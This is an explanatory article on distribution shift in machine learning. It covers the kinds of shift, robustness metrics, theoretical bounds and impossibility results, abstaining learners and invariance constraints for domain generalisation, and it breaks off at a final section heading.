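# Universal and shift-specific robustness methods in machine learning

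## What is a distribution shift, and what kinds are there?

A distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it is later used on. Such shifts are common because training data come from particular places and years, and people then use the model elsewhere. For example, a developer may train a tumour detector on tissue slides from a few hospitals and sell it to another hospital, where the laboratory stains and scans slides differently. The detector may then miss tumours it would have caught on slides from the original hospitals. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent such failures, but they disagree about whether one method could protect against every shift or whether a method has to fit the kind of shift.

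### Source, target and ordinary training

A model takes an input X (such as a tissue slide or a row of patient measurements) and predicts an outcome, or label, Y (such as tumour or no tumour). Statisticians treat each pair (X, Y) as a random draw from a joint probability distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of input and outcome. The training data come from the source distribution, P, and the data the model is used on come from the target distribution, Q. A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q.

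Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, and the developer wants a predictor f with a low expected loss under P. Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute that expectation. The developer therefore minimises the average loss over the n training examples, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, set out:

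$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This works because the examples come from P. The average of many independent draws lies close to the expected value, so a model with a low average loss on the examples will usually have a low loss on fresh draws from P too, provided that it has not memorised the examples. Developers check for memorising with a test set, which they keep out of training. A good test score provides a guarantee, but Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) stress in *Accuracy on the Line* that it covers only new samples from exactly the same distribution.

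The loss on the target splits into two terms:

$$E_Q[\ell] = E_P[\ell] + (E_Q[\ell] - E_P[\ell])$$

ERM and the test set deal with the first term. The bracket depends on Q, and more data from P won't shrink it. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme example in which a task has two labels and the target swaps their probabilities for every input. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, a model with 95% accuracy on the source has 5% on the target. Real shifts are much milder, and we can say something useful about them only if we know what has changed.

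### Which part of the distribution changes

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome given the input. P(Y) is the frequency of each outcome, and P(X|Y) is the mix of inputs among cases with the same outcome. Each pure shift changes one factor in one of these pairs and leaves the other unchanged. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of each shift in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*.

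The first factoring, P(X)P(Y|X), gives two kinds of shift. If P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, the result is an X-shift, or covariate shift. For example, a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones, but patients with the same measurements have the same risk as before. If P(Y|X) changes, the result is a Y|X-shift, or concept shift. For example, doctors revise a treatment protocol, and patients with identical records now have different outcomes than before. Textbook definitions of concept shift also require P(X) to stay fixed. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang, et al.) uses "Y|X-shift" for any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. This looser definition is more useful because real shifts usually involve changes in both.

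The second factoring gives label shift, in which P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but cause the same symptoms at both. In the converse case, P(X|Y) changes but P(Y) does not, as when a new scanner produces different images of a disease that is as common as before. This case has no standard name, though Butler and colleagues call it "anti-causal features shift."

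An X-shift does not change the best prediction for each input. A model can still become less accurate, for example when the target population has more older patients and the model was fitted mostly to younger ones. A Y|X-shift changes the best prediction, so even a model that had captured the source perfectly would now be wrong.

Y|X-shifts usually occur because the input leaves out something that affects the label. The lecture slides *Week 2* (2025), from Hongseok Namkoong's website, use rents as an example. An average one-bedroom flat costs $3,075 in Manhattan and $1,050 in Pittsburgh, so if a table lists the number of bedrooms but not the city, the same row can have very different rents. This is less of a problem with photographs, because people label them by looking at them, so the information they need is in the picture. Liu and colleagues therefore expect Y|X-shifts to be rarer in images,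 and found them to be the dominant kind of shift in tables.

The kinds of shift overlap. Suppose that 80% of people with a certain disease cough, as do 10% of everyone else. At a hospital where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, 80 ill patients and 90 others cough, so a patient with a cough has a 47% chance of having the disease. At a hospital where only 10 of 1,000 have it, 8 ill patients and 99 others cough, and the chance is about 7%. The disease has the same symptoms at both hospitals, so P(X|Y) is fixed, but P(Y|X) differs greatly and P(X) differs too. This label shift is therefore also a Y|X-shift in the first factoring. It is easier to correct than most Y|X-shifts because anyone who knows that P(X|Y) has stayed fixed can use the new disease rate to recompute every probability with the same arithmetic.

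Pure cases are also scarce. Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare, shifts that change several factors at once are more common than not.

### Subgroups, shortcuts and unseen inputs

Some names for shifts describe the make-up of the data instead of a single factor. In a subpopulation shift, source and target contain the same groups in different proportions. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes the source as a mixture $\sum_g \alpha_g P_g$ and the target as $\sum_g \beta_g P_g$, where the distribution within each group, $P_g$, is the same in both and only the weights differ. Such a shift can lower accuracy when a model performs poorly on some groups. In *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, a model that classifies land use from satellite images was right for 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of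 those from Africa. Its accuracy will drop when it goes from a mixture of regions to African images alone, even though its training data included Africa.

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the source but need not hold in the target. The standard example, also used in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025), is a photo classifier for cows and camels. Most of its training cows stand on grass and most of its camels on sand, so the background predicts the animal well. The classifier then misclassifies a cow on a beach. Yang and colleagues treat spurious correlation as one basic type of subpopulation shift, in which the groups are combinations of label and background. Their other types are imbalance between labels, imbalance between attributes such as backgrounds, and attributes missing from the training data.

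Whether a spurious correlation leads to an X-shift or a Y|X-shift depends on how much the input reveals about the label. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a source in which 90% of cats appear indoors and 90% of dogs outdoors, and a target with the pattern reversed. If the photographs are sharp, the animal determines the label, so P(Y|X) is the same in both and the change is an X-shift. If they are so blurred that only the background is recognisable, and cats and dogs are equally common, the probability that an animal photographed indoors is a cat falls from 90% in the source to 10% in the target, which is a Y|X-shift. For a model that relies on the background, the change acts as a Y|X-shift even when the photographs are sharp.

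Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same example to distinguish in-support from out-of-support shifts. The reversed target is in-support because one cat in ten in the source was already outdoors, so the source could have produced any photograph in the target. A shift is out-of-support if the target includes inputs that could not reasonably have come from the source, as when a classifier trained on daytime photographs has to work at night. In the cat example, the training data contain evidence that the setting is a poor guide, though ERM may give it too little weight. Daytime photographs leave the classifier's behaviour at night largely undetermined, so it has to extrapolate.

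This distinction is independent of the factorings. A shift towards older patients is an X-shift whether the source had few patients over 70 or none, but it is out-of-support only if the source had none. The distinction is also a matter of degree. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that in a shift from photographs to sketches, some sketches look almost like photographs but most do not.

### What the learner has to work with

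The problem depends on both the kind of shift and what the developer knows about the target distribution before deploying the model. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera or a country.

In domain generalisation, the developer has labelled data from several source domains and no data from the target. In one task from Koh and colleagues, developers train on tissue slides from some hospitals and test on slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. Another task does the same with wildlife camera traps. Developers hope that a pattern that holds in all the source domains will also hold in the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this has to be assumed, because there are no target data to check it, and that different algorithms make different assumptions.

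In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer also has unlabelled inputs from the target. For example, the new hospital sends its slides before any pathologist has marked the tumours. The developer can then see how P(X) has changed and adjust for it, but cannot tell directly from unlabelled slides whether P(Y|X) has changed too, because that depends on the labels.

A few labels from the target help considerably. If a pathologist at the new hospital labels fifty slides, the developer has direct evidence about P(Y|X) there, though from a small sample. Labeling takes time and money, and privacy law can hinder adapting a model to patient data, as Butler and colleagues note.

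At the other extreme, the developer has a single source domain and no information about the target. There is no second domain to compare with the first, so any protection beyond ERM has to come from a guess about the shift or from outside data.

### How researchers score robustness

Average accuracy on the target is the obvious measure, but it hides some failures and exaggerates others, so researchers have added several more.

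Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues show why it matters in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They made a dataset, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A model trained with ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test data but 60.0% on its worst group.

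Accuracy on the line is a nearly linear relationship between models' source accuracy and their target accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained many different models on the same source and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation of both axes. The line usually ran below the diagonal, so the models lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount. One exception was tissue slides from a new hospital, where models with 95% source accuracy had target accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

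Effective robustness measures how far a model rises above that line. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced it with a pair of imaginary models. One falls from 80% on the source to 75% on the target, the other from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly better on the target, but it has lost 14 points where the first lost 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define

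$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{target}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{source}}(f))$$

where β is the target accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with the same source accuracy. A value of zero means that the model is as robust as its source accuracy would suggest and no more. A high value is not enough to recommend a model, since a training method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both distributions.

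Relative regret compares the source-trained model's error on the target with the lowest target error that any model in the same class can achieve. Liu and colleagues divide the first error by the second and subtract one. If the source-trained model errs on 20% of target cases and the best model on 10%, the relative regret is 100%. If both err on 20%, it is zero, because the target is hard but training on the source has not added any error.

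### One method for each shift, or one for all

A shift-specific method relies on an assumption about what changes and what stays fixed. Developers use a universal method without any information about the kind of shift, hoping it will make the model robust.

Liu and colleagues favor shift-specific methods, arguing that different shifts need different solutions. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023), a version of the same study last revised in August 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues write that "algorithms must be grounded in the specific shifts they address". Butler and colleagues come to a similar view from medicine, writing that "there is no universal algorithm that can address data shifts". In their hypothetical example, a model for predicting sepsis fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution there and reweight the data, a standard correction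 for an X-shift, but this hardly helps. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings, and the right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

The opposing hope is more often assumed than stated. Liu and colleagues attribute it to many researchers who study X-shifts with the implicit goal of a single robust model. The *Week 2* slides connect the question "Can we get a universally good model?" with human vision, which copes with nearly any change of scene. Some experiments were encouraging. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers and found that one intervention, training on larger and more diverse data, helped against several natural shifts, although it fell far short of closing the gap. CLIP, a model that OpenAI later trained on a very large collection of captioned images, lost much less accuracy than earlier models on many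 shifts, as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) recounts. Another candidate for a universal method is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the worst loss over a chosen set of distributions around the training data. Koh and colleagues called it an open question whether one general-purpose training algorithm could do well on all their datasets without accounting for the structure of each shift.

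The two camps often have different data in mind. A method that receives no information about the target produces one model from a given set of training data, and that model gives one answer for each input. If the same description of a flat goes with a rent of $3,075 in one target and $1,050 in another, the model's answer will be wrong in at least one of them. Photographs rarely create this conflict, because a picture of a cat has the same correct label in every target, so a single model could do well on all of them.

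## When can training data say anything about test data?

Any prediction about unseen target labels rests on an assumption about how the target relates to the source. Some of these assumptions are so natural that developers never state them, but a case with a single input shows that an assumption is always necessary.

### One input and two possible targets

Suppose a table of flats records only the number of bedrooms, and every flat has one bedroom, so the input x is the same in every row. The label is 1 if the rent is above $2,000 and 0 otherwise. In the source, P(Y=1|x) = 0.9. The developer will use the model in either city A, where this probability is also 0.9, or city B, where it is 0.1.

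| Prediction | Accuracy in city A | Accuracy in city B |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Always 0 | 10% | 90% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

A model could also predict 1 with any other probability p. Its accuracy would then be 0.1 + 0.8p in city A and 0.9 − 0.8p in city B. The two always add up to 100%, so no rule can guarantee more than 50% in both cities.

More source data would make the estimate of 0.9 more precise but wouldn't identify the city. Unlabelled target data don't help either, because both cities supply the same row repeated. Labelled target data do help, since the majority label among three flats identifies the right city 97% of the time. Without labels, the developer has to make an assumption. Assuming an X-shift rules out city B, so the developer should predict 1. ERM also predicts 1, so it relies on the same assumption, even if the developer hasn't considered it.

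Relative regret measures how much a wrong assumption increases a model's error. A model with 30% error where 20% is attainable has a relative regret of 0.5, meaning that it makes 50% more errors than necessary. Always predicting 1 has a relative regret of 0 in city A and 8 in city B, while the coin toss has a relative regret of 4 in both.

A fall in accuracy is not enough to determine the regret. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives the example of an employment prediction model trained on data from West Virginia, which is 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If the best possible model for Maryland was also wrong on 39% of cases, the regret would be zero and Maryland would just be harder to predict. If the best model was wrong on 30%, the regret would be 0.3.

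### A bound on the target error

Real problems have many inputs, and source and target usually have something in common. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that shows what they need to have in common. It applies to classification with two labels. For every model h in a class H, which contains all the models the developer is willing to consider, the target error ε_Q(h) satisfies

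$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \varepsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(P_X, Q_X) + \lambda$$

The source error ε_P(h) is what training reduces and an ordinary test set measures.

The divergence d compares source and target inputs by how often two models in H disagree on each. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of models in H. Disagreement matters because a developer cannot use source data to choose between two models that agree on nearly every source input. If the same two models disagree on 30% of target inputs, one of them must be wrong on at least 15% of target inputs. A developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, since a large divergence makes them easy to separate. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most model classes, so developers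 approximate it.

The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model. It is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[\varepsilon_P(h) + \varepsilon_Q(h)]$$

The proof compares h with the best joint model, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their rate on the source plus half the divergence. On the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_P(h) + ε_P(h*). Adding the target error of h* gives the bound. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

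The value of λ determines whether the source data are useful for the target. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter that moves from one group of users to a new user. The new user receives different mail, but people mostly agree on what is spam, so one filter can work for everyone and λ is small. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, so a model chosen for its low source error will do badly on the target. In the flats example, the inputs are identical, so the divergence is zero. For city B, the source and target errors of any prediction add up to 1, so λ = 1. The bound for always predicting 1 is then 0.1 + 0 + 1 = 1.1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

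Computing λ requires target labels, which the developers who most need it don't have. λ also rises with noise, even when there is no failure to transfer. Suppose source and target are identical and even the best model errs on 30% of cases. Then λ is 0.6, and the bound for that model is 90% error, although its true error is 30% and its relative regret is zero.

### Why ruling out a Y|X-shift is not enough

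Earlier work had shown that a small divergence and a small λ together are enough for learning, even with ERM. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that an X-shift assumption cannot replace either condition, even though source and target labels cannot conflict if P(Y|X) never changes. If only one of the two conditions holds, then for every learner that receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, there is some X-shift on which, with probability at least one half, the learner gets at least half of the target wrong.

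Their construction puts evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points are the source, all with label 0, and the even-numbered points are the target. The models are thresholds, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. No point belongs to both source and target, so the X-shift assumption holds whatever labels the even points have. The points interleave, so the divergence is tiny. But the even points could all have label 0 or all have label 1. The learner gets the same data either way, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, as in the two-cities example.

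A small λ without a small divergence fails for a different reason. Suppose the whole target lies in a thin slice of the line where the source has hardly any data. Some threshold then has low error on both source and target, because mistakes in the slice add little to the source error. But the source data do not determine the labels in the slice, so the learner cannot tell which threshold that is.

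The same work illustrates the choice between universal and shift-specific methods by comparing ERM with reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. In its example, the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 again above 0.9. The target contains only inputs above 0.9. ERM predicts 0 for every input above a threshold of 0.7, so it has 10% source error, all above 0.9. Reweighting concentrates training on the inputs above 0.9, so the model predicts 1 there. If the labels in that region are the same in the target, reweighting gets every target case right and ERM gets every one wrong. If they have flipped, the results reverse. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, so they cannot help a developer choose between the two methods.

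Unlabelled target data can still be useful. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) describes settings in which, under further assumptions, such data provably reduce the number of source labels a learner needs.

### When source and target contain different inputs

Later theorists replaced λ with an explicit Y|X term, the average gap between source and target outcome probabilities for the same input. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found that this term has no definite value when the shift is out-of-support. For example, if a hospital has never had a patient over 70, its data distribution is compatible with any risk for a 75-year-old there, so the average gap over such patients is undetermined.

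Their reformulation compares each target input with source inputs near it. Optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost of moving probability, supplies the pairs. A small penalty term makes the pairing unique. The X-shift, S_X, is the cost of the transport. The Y|X-shift, S_{Y|X}, is the average distance between the outcome distributions of paired inputs. The new bound is

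$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \varepsilon_P(h) + L_h L'_\ell\, S_X + L_\ell\, S_{Y|X}$$

where L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with its input, and L_ℓ and L'_ℓ limit how fast the loss changes with the label and with the prediction. The bound covers regression and classification with many labels as well as the two-label case. For city B it is also much tighter. The inputs are identical, so S_X = 0, and the outcome probabilities differ by 0.8. With absolute error as the loss, the bound is 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which is exactly the error of always predicting 1.

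Both shift terms can now be estimated from finite samples, whereas λ and the older Y|X term could not be estimated without further knowledge. Chen and Xia tested their estimators on data from a competition to predict the stability of enzymes, with about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. They trained on 60 families and computed the bound for each of the other 120. The bound followed the actual test errors closely. The estimates also showed a large Y|X-shift between families, to which Chen and Xia attribute the poor results of most competitors. On PACS, a set of images in different styles, the bound was looser but still followed the trend.

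The method can measure a shift, but it needs labelled target data to estimate S_{Y|X}, so it doesn't get around the impossibility theorems. Noisy labels also inflate the estimate. City A has no shift, but a random flat from the source and a random flat from city A have different labels 18% of the time, so the estimated Y|X-shift is 0.18.

### What several source domains add

The usual theory of domain generalisation, where the learner has no target data, treats the domains as a random sample. For example, the learner trains on m slides from each of n hospitals drawn from a large population, and the goal is a low average error on new hospitals from that population. This is already a strong assumption, because it means that future hospitals differ from past ones only by chance.

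Under this assumption, *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) bounds how far ERM falls short of the best model in its class. With m examples from each of n domains, the bound shrinks roughly like 1/√(mn) + 1/√n, even if P(Y|X) differs between domains. The number of hospitals therefore matters separately from the total number of slides. Leaving out constants, a million slides give 0.001 + 0.1 if they come from 100 hospitals and 0.001 + 0.32 if they come from 10.

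*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022), an expanded version of the work, added lower bounds that hold for every learning algorithm. The bounds cover three settings. In each, there are two labels, the loss counts errors, the goal is a low average error over new domains, and P(Y\|X) is the same in every domain.

| Assumption about the domains | How ERM's shortfall shrinks |
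|---|---|
| Same P(Y\|X), nothing more | Like 1/√(mn) + 1/√n |
| Same P(Y\|X), and any two domains at most a distance σ apart | As above with many domains; with few, the domain part is at most σ |
| Same P(Y\|X), and the same possible inputs with bounded differences in frequency | Like 1/√(mn), if the model class can fit the training data |

In each setting, the lower bound shrinks at the same rate as ERM's shortfall. Gouk and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose method can substantially outperform ERM in these settings, and suggest that this may help explain why specialised methods had struggled to beat it in experiments.

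The result is narrower than the title suggests, since it leaves out Y|X-shifts and worst-group accuracy. It also concerns the hardest problem in each setting, so a method could still beat ERM on most problems that people care about. Some of the hard problems are odd. In the first setting, the 1/√n part of the lower bound comes from problems in which each domain is a single example repeated m times, as if each hospital supplied m copies of one slide.

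Knowledge about the task offers a way past these limits. Gouk and colleagues placed handwritten digits at different positions on a larger canvas and treated each position as a domain. A convolutional network designed to ignore position needed very few training domains to come close to its best possible error, while a plain network needed many more. When the domains also differed in the digits' rotation, which neither design ignores, the convolutional network needed more domains too. The guarantee requires every model in the class to have the invariance from the start, so a developer cannot obtain the guarantee by searching the same training data for invariant models. Methods that try to learn invariances from the source domains need assumptions of their own.

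Newer theory still needs restrictions. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) call unrestricted domain generalisation infeasible and assume that every target distribution stays close to a common reference.

### How far no-free-lunch arguments reach

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to give a quicker argument against universal methods. They state that, under common conditions on the loss, all learning algorithms have the same accuracy on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible labelling of those inputs. For example, two unseen inputs with binary labels have four possible labellings. Any pair of predictions is entirely right for one, half right for two and entirely wrong for one, so its average accuracy is 50%.

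The average gives equal weight to every labelling, and nearly all labellings of a large set of inputs look like random noise. Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorems, explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it meets. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure and that neural networks suit it well. A learner biased towards simple labellings, those a short computer program could produce, can do well on all problems with simple answers, so the theorems may restrict practice very little.

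Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a different objection in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022). The theorems treat an algorithm as a function of data alone, but ERM also takes in a class of models, which the user chooses, and has a guarantee relative to that class. No class has an absolute justification, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also concludes, but the relative guarantee is still useful. The same reasoning supports shift-specific methods, which take in an assumption about the shift and can be guaranteed to work well only if that assumption is true.

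These replies rebut the claim that all methods are equally good. They are much weaker against the two-city example, which requires only two targets that the developer cannot rule out. A preference for simplicity would resolve the example of the odd and even points, because a single label for the whole line is simpler than one that alternates at every step. But it would not determine the rent of a one-bedroom flat, since Manhattan and Pittsburgh are both ordinary places. The impossibility results therefore matter more for tabular data than for photographs.

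### Learners that may decline to answer

The impossibility theorems also assume that the model must answer for every input. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that a guarantee under arbitrary shifts needs either structural assumptions or a learner that is allowed to abstain.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced a version of this called PQ learning. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which h will answer. If f(x) is the correct label, the goal is

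$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin S] + \Pr_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \ne f(x),\ x \in S] \le \epsilon$$

with high probability. The model must rarely abstain on source inputs and rarely give a wrong answer on target inputs. Without the first requirement it could succeed by always abstaining, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. The guarantee holds for any target inputs, even ones an adversary has picked. It does assume that the correct label of each input stays the same and, in the basic version, that f belongs to a known class of limited complexity.

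Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains h in the ordinary way. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with h on the source inputs but disagrees with it on many target inputs. The source data cannot show which of the two is right, so the model abstains wherever they disagree rather than risk an error. The search repeats until no such classifier is left. These disagreements are the same ones that make up the divergence in the 2010 bound. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds on Rejectron to give developers a practical test for X-shifts that would harm a model's performance.

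However, the model may abstain on most of the target. A lung-scan classifier from before 2019 might decline to classify nearly all scans of COVID-19 patients, which would at least alert the hospital to something new. Abstaining can also do harm. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for face classifiers trained mostly on light-skinned people, because the classifiers would abstain mainly on people with darker skin, and recommend collecting more diverse data. Noise weakens the guarantee further. If the best classifier errs on a fraction η of both source and target, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below the order of √η. Ignoring constants, the bound is 10% for 1% noise. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) develops an alternative that assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention and minimises the total penalty.

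*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner accept or reject the target as a whole. The learner must accept if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, and whenever it accepts, its classifier must have low target error. One of the paper's tests compares the averages of the inputs, their squares and their products across the two samples, and rejects if any of them differ too much. This method runs efficiently for several simple classes of models when the source inputs follow a known distribution such as a Gaussian. For some other classes, any such learner needs far more computing time than ordinary learning does.

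Neither approach helps with the two cities. The target inputs are identical to the source inputs, so a testable learner has to accept and a PQ learner has to answer almost every time. In city B, both would predict 1 and be wrong 90% of the time. PQ learning excludes city B by assuming that labels stay the same. The testable version for noisy labels allows an error proportional to λ, which is 1 here, and Klivans and colleagues proved that no such learner can avoid the dependence on λ. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a more recent PQ algorithm, but its error bound still includes the target error of a reference classifier from the class. Allowing a learner to abstain can compensate for a large divergence between source and target inputs, but a developer still needs target labels or subject knowledge to judge whether P(Y|X) has changed.

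## Can one invariance rule work for every shift?

A developer with labelled data from several hospitals can look for patterns that hold in all of them and train a model to rely on those patterns. Many domain generalisation algorithms automate this search. They divide the model into a representation φ, which turns the input X into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which turns those numbers into a label. For tumour slides, a good representation would keep the shape of the cells and drop the colour of the stain, since the colour depends on the laboratory. The algorithm has no direct information about which features to keep, so it uses a rule about how φ may vary between domains and adds a penalty to the ERM loss when φ breaks that rule.

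### Three rules for a stable representation

*Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) groups popular algorithms by three such rules, or constraints. In the table, E is the domain and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

| Constraint | What must be the same in every domain | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi \perp E$ | The distribution of the representation | MMD, DANN, CORAL |
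| $Y \perp E \mid \phi$ | The label probabilities for each value of the representation | IRM, VREx |
| $\phi \perp E \mid Y$ | The distribution of the representation among cases with the same label | C-MMD, CDANN |

Algorithms in the same row differ in how they measure a violation. MMD is named after maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions, and penalises that distance between the representations of different domains. CORAL penalises differences between the covariances of those representations. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from φ, and trains φ to make those predictions fail. C-MMD and CDANN apply the MMD and DANN penalties separately to each label. IRM, or invariant risk minimisation, looks for a representation on which a single predictor has the lowest possible loss in every domain. VREx penalises differences in loss between domains.

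These constraints can conflict. In the earlier example, a disease has the same symptoms at two hospitals but is ten times as common at the first. Suppose φ records only whether a patient coughs. Among people with the disease, and among people without it, coughing is equally common at both hospitals, so φ ⊥ E | Y holds. But 17% of patients cough at the first hospital and 10.7% at the second, which breaks φ ⊥ E. A coughing patient is also far more likely to have the disease at the first hospital, which breaks Y ⊥ E | φ. Enforcing either of the broken constraints would push the model away from using a real symptom.

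Under an X-shift, by contrast, one hospital might have older patients than another while the risk at each age is the same at both. A representation that records age then satisfies Y ⊥ E | φ but violates φ ⊥ E.

### How a nuisance becomes associated with the label

Kaur and colleagues argue that the right constraint depends on the process that generated the data. They describe this process with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Causal features X_c affect both the label Y and the input X, while nuisance attributes A affect only X. For a handwritten digit, X_c is the shape and A might be the colour of the ink. The training data include X, Y and perhaps A, but never X_c on its own.

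In this set-up, P(A|Y) may change from one domain to the next, but P(Y|X_c) may not. The goal is a predictor that has the same loss under all such changes, and the lowest loss possible given that restriction. To reach it, the algorithm should impose on φ whatever independence constraints X_c itself satisfies. These depend on how the attribute is related to the label, and Kaur and colleagues distinguish four relations:

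- Independent: the attribute has no association with the label. For example, hospitals stain tissue differently, but the stain has nothing to do with whether a slide contains a tumour.
- Causal: the label determines the attribute, at least in part. The makers of Waterbirds chose most backgrounds to match the type of bird.
- Confounded: something else affects both. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of product reviews. Books may get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers may also be more likely to mark a review as helpful. Positive reviews then get more helpful votes even if tone has no effect on helpfulness.
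- Selected: whether a case enters the data depends on both the attribute and the label. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many, but most romantic comedies do, the data will contain an association between genre and rating.

### Reading the graph

The paths between X_c and A determine which constraint X_c satisfies. An association can pass along a path in either direction unless a variable on the path blocks it. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases where it has the same value. A collider, which is a variable that two arrows on the path point into, blocks the association unless it is conditioned on. Any other variable lets the association through unless it is conditioned on. The path through the input X can be ignored because X is a collider.

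Product reviews can illustrate both confounding and selection. Let Y be whether readers mark a review as helpful, X_c whether the review is detailed, and A whether its tone is positive.

Under confounding, the type of product, C, affects both the votes and the tone, so the path is X_c → Y ← C → A. Y is a collider and blocks the path, so φ ⊥ A is correct. Suppose there are 400 reviews, with 100 for each combination of detailed or brief and book or other product. All book reviews are positive and all others are negative, and readers find a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones are detailed. Among helpful reviews, however, half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones are detailed, because a negative review is never about a book and so is helpful only if it is detailed.

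Under selection, tone does not affect the votes, and readers find all of the detailed reviews helpful and none of the brief ones. There are again 400 reviews, 100 for each combination of detailed or brief and positive or negative. The site then deletes half of the unhelpful negative reviews before anyone collects the data. If S is whether a review survives, the path is X_c → Y → S ← A. The dataset contains only surviving reviews, which conditions on the collider S and opens the path, so φ ⊥ A is wrong. Comparing only reviews with the same label blocks the path at Y, so φ ⊥ A | Y is correct.

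| Reviews examined | Detailed share of positive reviews | Detailed share of negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Confounding, all | 50% | 50% |
| Confounding, helpful only | 50% | 100% |
| Selection, all | 50% | 67% |
| Selection, helpful only | 100% | 100% |

Enforcing φ ⊥ A on the selected data would penalise the model for encoding a review's level of detail, even though the level of detail predicts the label perfectly.

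In the causal case, the path X_c → Y → A also stays open unless we condition on the label Y. Both constraints hold for an independent attribute. So φ ⊥ A is valid for independent and confounded attributes, and φ ⊥ A | Y is valid for independent, causal and selected ones.

### The theorem and its limits

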